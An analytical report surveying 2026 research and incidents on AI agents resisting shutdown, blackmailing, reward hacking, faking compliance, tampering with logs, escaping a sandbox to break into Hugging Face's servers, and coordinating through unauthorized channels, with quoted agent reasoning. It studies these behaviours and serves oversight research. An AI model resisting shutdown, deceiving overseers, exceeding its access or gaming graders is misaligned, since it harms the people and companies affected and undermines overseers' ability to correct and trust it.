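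In the latest version of the study, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models had rates of 25 percent or more. Language models scored the runs and mostly agreed with one another, but no human checked their scores.

Each scenario had two versions. One demanded the result, and the other only mentioned the benefits of achieving it. Out of 473 pairings of a model with a scenario, 109 produced violations under both versions, 50 only under the demand and 30 only under the softer wording. Agents therefore sometimes cheat even when the result isn't demanded. The setting could matter far more than the wording. In two nearly identical tasks with research data, agents committed violations in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant application.

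When the models later judged their own runs, they rated most of their violations as unethical, including 46 of 49 for Grok 4.20. Thorstad took GPT-4o's rejection of the tumor plan as a sign that systems that understand people's meaning well are less prone to crude errors. These results weaken that inference, because the models could classify an action as wrong and still take it when it helped them meet their target.

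### Shutdown as an obstacle

The best-known tests of this kind come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. In each trial, a model solves a series of math problems and runs a command to get each one. Partway through, the model gets a warning that running the command again will shut it down. Palisade counts the model as resisting if it interferes with the shutdown and goes on to answer more problems.

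*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. Telling them to allow it in the user's message reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the message said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

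Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though that is where developers put standing instructions that outrank the user's. "The Law of Stop" concludes that instructions alone can't guarantee that a model will stop, because even a firm instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs".

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked for the math problems to be solved and for shutdown to go ahead without always making clear which took priority. In their version of the test, they counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of runs with no advance instruction and in 84 percent when the prompt told it to allow shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority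 and explained how to comply. Compliance stayed at 100 percent when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it, a condition in which one would expect a drive to survive to show up.

A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, got similar results with another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 runs with a version of DeepMind's.

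Palisade's researchers answered that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They also think that models resist largely to finish the task. But they don't accept that ambiguous instructions fully explain the resistance. Some models still resisted when told that shutdown took priority, and ambiguity doesn't explain why moving that instruction to the system prompt increased resistance. They agree that finding a behavior in one setup reveals little about when else it will occur.

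The two groups agree that shutdown would have prevented the models from finishing a task, and that some models removed this obstacle with no sign that they valued their own survival. One would expect this behavior when the conditions for resistance hold, and it is enough for the argument from steering. The groups disagree about how easily people can control this resistance.

One critic of the DeepMind reply argued that each added instruction rules out only one instrumental step, and developers can't list them all. A DeepMind researcher suggested that the rest could be covered by a general instruction, such as never to do anything the developers would object to if they fully understood it. Lee and colleagues' results partly support both views. Agents were far more likely to obey a rule when it came directly from the user, but some still broke it, and more did so under pressure to finish.

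Thorstad gives four reasons not to conclude much about catastrophe from Palisade's results. The tests involved no significant harm, they covered only one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions reduced it further. Later studies have covered many more tasks and found failures in other models, though still with nothing serious at stake.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

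*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) turned recordings of agents doing software work into shutdown tests. The researchers inserted a shutdown request at some point in a recording and gave a model the conversation up to there. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the overall failure rate was between 0.8 and 3.6 percent, depending on the set of tasks.

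An earlier round of tests offered no way to check, and the failure rates were mostly higher. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files and other data that the agents had to read, where the right response was to keep working. On one set of tasks, the results were:

| Model | Failed to stop for a real request it could check | Failed to stop for a real request it couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
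| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of the failures in the middle column may have been sensible caution, because an agent that stops for anyone who asks is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly anyone. Fable 5 did best overall once it could check whether a request was real, since it stopped for every real request and had fallen for only one fake.

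Some agents checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and carried on working, so caution doesn't explain all the failures. In tests based on recorded conversations with real developers, 60.8 percent of the failures came after a successful check. Agents often carried on because their work was unfinished. When a message told Kimi K3 to stop because its budget was nearly gone, it took this as a reason to finish quickly.

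These tests measure only how an agent responds to a request. The agents had no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown mechanism, and an agent that persuaded people never to send a request would count as fully compliant.

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conversations where a simulated person leaves the agent to handle a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access. They define self-preservation by behavior, as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Fifteen models did this in an average of 26.4 percent of conversations, ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include arguing or stalling, but in 70 percent of these cases the person didn't get the outcome they needed. In 43 percent, the agent appeared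 to comply, but its tool-use record showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence of a motive other than finishing the task. Agents sometimes cited their own fate as a reason, and only lowering the stakes for the agent made this less common. Agents blocked the outcome and cited self-preservation in 24 percent of conversations when they faced deletion, but in 12 percent when they faced restriction. In the DeepMind tests, by contrast, the threat of replacement made no difference once the instructions were clear. An agent's stated reason may not be what drives its behavior, and agents may be imitating the many machines in human writing that plead for their lives.

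### Does it matter if the agent is playing a role?

In a test by Anthropic, an agent at an invented company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The agent threatened to reveal the affair. "The Law of Stop" reports that leading models did this in 79 to 96 percent of runs. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says that every detail of the setup pointed toward blackmail, so the model simply continued the story. He endorses the view that behavior so dependent on context is role-play and not a property of the model itself. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that such a model only appears to deceive, because it has no interests of its own to serve.

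The same objection could apply to the shutdown tests. In DeepMind's first setup, a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply included text about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

If an agent with a real email account role-plays a blackmailer, it sends a real threat, and the immediate harm is the same as if it were not role-playing. Boudry largely accepts this, and says that role-play equivalent to deception is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. A model can also have a dangerous disposition that shows only in some contexts, just as a fragile glass breaks only under certain conditions.

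The explanation does matter for predicting when the harm will occur. If agents are acting out stories, we should worry most about dramatic situations and least about dull ones. The evidence that they are acting out stories is weak. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent where it said it was a test. A model playing along with an obvious fiction should have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have influenced both what the model said and what it did.

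A read-only folder or a missing signature is also an undramatic obstacle. In tests with such obstacles, the agents' behavior changed with the pressure to finish, the source of the rule and the available ways out. Boudry's description of programmed goals as narrow and dependent on context fits these results better than role-play does. But a narrow goal was enough to make some agents break a rule they had just written down. Some agents also confirmed that a stop request was genuine and kept working, which doesn't fit his claim in the "Human Progress" essay that language models are "completely indifferent" to interruption.

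### How much depends on the model and the situation

Current agents sometimes get around obstacles that people put there on purpose, and often they know what they are doing. This is evidence for step 2 of the argument, that steering extends to human interference. But a model's rate in one study can be a poor guide to its rate in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation in Zhang and colleagues' study, and a preview version broke limits in 43.8 percent of Li and colleagues' runs. Yet the model made unsafe requests in only 4.2 percent of the ImpasseBench runs with a barrier, and failed to stop in at most 1.1 percent of tests on each of Biyani and colleagues' three sets of tasks.

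Models from the same company can also differ greatly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 64 percent and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4 percent. But newer models don't always do better. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that violations had become less common in five and more common in four. Of the four increases, only those for Grok and GPT were clearly too large to be chance. Grok's rate rose from 40 percent to 62.8 percent between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3 percent to 21.2 percent between versions 5.1 and 5.5.

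A low failure rate can also be misleading, because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues reduce this problem by basing their tests on real developer conversations. When two language models tried to tell tests from real use, they judged these conversations to be about as test-like as transcripts of actual use. Qwen 3.8 27B still failed to stop in 6.1 percent of them, while four of the other models had no recorded failures.

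## What did the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a set of 898 security problems called ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to do this. Each problem requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The barriers the agents got past protected real companies, unlike the locked folders and invented company rules in the controlled tests.

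OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' behavior for METR and Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Most were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

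### What happened

The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could fetch software from a shared store of packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began during training on May 8, when an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by late May some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

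On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day an agent stuck on an impossible task found that other agents could read the names of folders it created, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the public ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they started looking for ways to fool the grader. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and shared them. Many agents thought Hugging Face's data might reveal how the grader worked.

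On July 11 the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They reached 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them stopped abruptly early on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

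OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent took part. But most apparently never found the board, so we can't tell how many would have joined if they had.

### Steering toward a passing grade

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join in, although a longer run also gives an agent more time to find the board.

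The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated. Some kept working on the attack for days after they had the answer, but this didn't improve their scores. Their mistake was understandable, because the task instructions said that other approaches would fail.

This helps identify their target, much as the broken program in job 101 distinguished two targets that had looked the same. An agent steering toward an honest solution would have reported that its task was impossible, and one steering only toward the correct flag would have submitted that flag. Many of these agents did neither, which fits a third target, a passing grade under the rules they thought applied.

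The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. In the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues, at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to make a command appear to return a false result. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests. Finding any in the transcripts seems to conflict with OpenAI's technical report, which found that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both investigations found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated grader, with little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

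### Working for the group

Some agents turned from their own tasks to gathering whatever might be useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
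| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Following an assignment or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, but the third row fits the idea of an instrumental step well. Many of these agents had no clear account of how the access would help them pass. They expected it to be useful to someone.

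A few agents acted as coordinators. One with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. For instance, some set traps that would report how the grader worked once the agents themselves had submitted their answers and stopped running.

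The group was far from coherent. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. Despite this confusion, the group made progress because hundreds of agents could try different approaches at once and share whatever worked.

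### Four patterns, and where they came from

OpenAI identified four patterns of behavior that contributed to the incident:

- Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend.
- Refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible.
- Communicating through channels that OpenAI had not authorized.
- Adopting goals from other agents.

An internal research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents while agents were already misusing the package store. The company later reviewed the training records and found that some of the same behavior had become more common during a run that contributed to this model.

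In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded for that too. Probing of this kind became more common over the training run. Unauthorized messages stayed about as common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

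The behavioral selection model would predict this if the methods earned rewards. But this is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI searched the records with monitors it had improved after learning what to look for, and it didn't compare this model with one whose training had never rewarded such shortcuts. Wijk and colleagues couldn't check the explanation because their investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training.

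### Which explanation fits best?

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. On this reading, the attack was a series of instrumental steps toward an assigned task, which explains why so many of the agents had impossible tasks and why they sought credentials. But the assignment was to use one particular weakness in one program, so an agent that breaks into another company to fool a grader is no longer steering toward the task as instructed.

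Reward-seeking explains this better, since the agents reasoned constantly about what the grader would accept. But it doesn't explain as well why some agents gave up their own chances of passing. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing if it carries on, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. Running the experiment would lower the agent's own expected passes by 0.05 and raise the others' combined total by 2. An agent that wants as many agents as possible to pass would run it, but one that seeks only its own reward would not.

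Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag in a way they thought would disqualify them. One had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to end its run. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." So a weak concern for the other agents may have been enough to make an agent volunteer.

That concern could be a habit from training. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began when agents generalized from exercises in which they were supposed to collaborate. Habits also explain why agents so readily searched the package store for a way out. But they don't explain the whole attack. No training task had taught the agents to break into Hugging Face to learn about a grader, so they had to work out that plan from what they found.

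Agents may also have picked up aims from one another through the board. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack joined in. One agent paused after recognizing that its task didn't cover running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. The agents passed on these messages themselves, whereas researchers had supplied the records in the goal-drift experiments.

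The 90 percent figure overstates how persuasive the board was, though. Nearly all the agents on it had similar tasks and the same belief about the grader, so many may have just learned a new method for an aim they already had. The agents that spent their time on other agents' problems are better evidence that an aim had spread.

These explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another route, training had made them more likely to cheat and to contact one another, and the board let one agent's discovery change what hundreds of others did. OpenAI could test this by running the same tasks again in a secure copy of the environment and changing one thing at a time. One change would be to tell the agents how the grader works. Reward-seeking would explain most of what they did if they then stopped as soon as they had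 the flag, but not if they kept collecting credentials.

### Was it a freak event?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required several unlikely things to happen together. The blogger thezvi, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), calls the independent findings "exactly what has been predicted". Thezvi's post from the day before, *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic.

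The conditions were unusual. The agents had been told to attack one program, which may have made them more likely to attack something else, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task, the instructions and surrounding software from its public products reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100. This supports Christiano's view that people can control a great deal through the prompt. But if 10 percent of 30,000 agents would otherwise compromise outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 30 that did.

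The offensive tasks don't fully explain the behavior, because many agents wrote in their reasoning that they had exceeded their authorization. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents refused to take part. When one proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, another rejected the idea as manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it, although both were involved in breaking into real servers. So these agents had other targets that conflicted with passing the test, but they usually put passing the test first. In a search of all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human but did not do it.

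### Reports from ordinary use

Users have reported smaller incidents outside any test. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI together with suspicious behavior or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420, and a second scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored 5 or more.

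They call these incidents "scheming-related", but the category is much broader than the schemers in the behavioral selection model. It includes agents that simply ignored an instruction or lied about having finished something. Others look more like steering around an obstacle:

- An agent that had lost its access to a chat service took over another agent's account and kept posting.
- An agent that was allowed only to make plans reportedly started a second agent that could edit files.
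- A coding agent noted that it was in read-only mode, then gave itself permission to write.

In the highest-scoring case, an agent proposed a change to widely used open-source software. When the volunteer who maintained it declined, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which didn't call for anything like this.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. This doesn't establish that agents became more likely to misbehave, because a fivefold increase in their use would produce about the same rise even if the rate of misbehavior stayed constant. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many uneventful runs there were for each reported incident.

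The reports have other weaknesses. X users aren't typical, screenshots can be fake, and most problems probably go unreported. The scoring model agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other, but this was tested on only 52 posts. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility. An agent that deletes the wrong files may also have misunderstood the request. The survey is good evidence that agents sometimes get around restrictions in ordinary use, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often they do.

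The count has continued under the name Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had counted 319 in the month that ended on March 12, so either the number fell by about half by June or the two counts aren't comparable. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) relies on the same July figures, so it isn't independent confirmation.

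### What the incident means for the five steps

The incident supports step 2 most clearly. OpenAI had deliberately isolated the agents, and after it closed the first routes out in early July, new agents found others within about two days. There is less evidence about how the agents respond to direct opposition. As Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the board that its route no longer worked.

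The incident supports half of step 3. The agents gathered credentials, computing resources and access because these seemed useful for passing, and some did so for the group's benefit. But they did not put their own continued operation above everything else. One agent agreed to a test after another told it to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Other agents could carry on toward the same target, as with Bostrom's copies. Neither investigation tested whether an agent would resist a person trying to shut it down.

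We also don't know whether any of these agents had a target that would outlast its task. The agent that started the July board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. In both cases, the means of reaching a target outlasted the agents that had found them, but this doesn't show that the target itself would have survived a new prompt or further training.

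On step 4, the agents' target conflicted with their instructions and with another company's security, but the attack didn't threaten anyone's survival. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse for a passing grade.

The evidence on step 5 is mixed, because people were too late to prevent the harm but could still regain control. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were using the store as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. In July, the company noticed suspicious activity eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and only after Hugging Face had contained the attack. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the tests and took the research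 model out of use.
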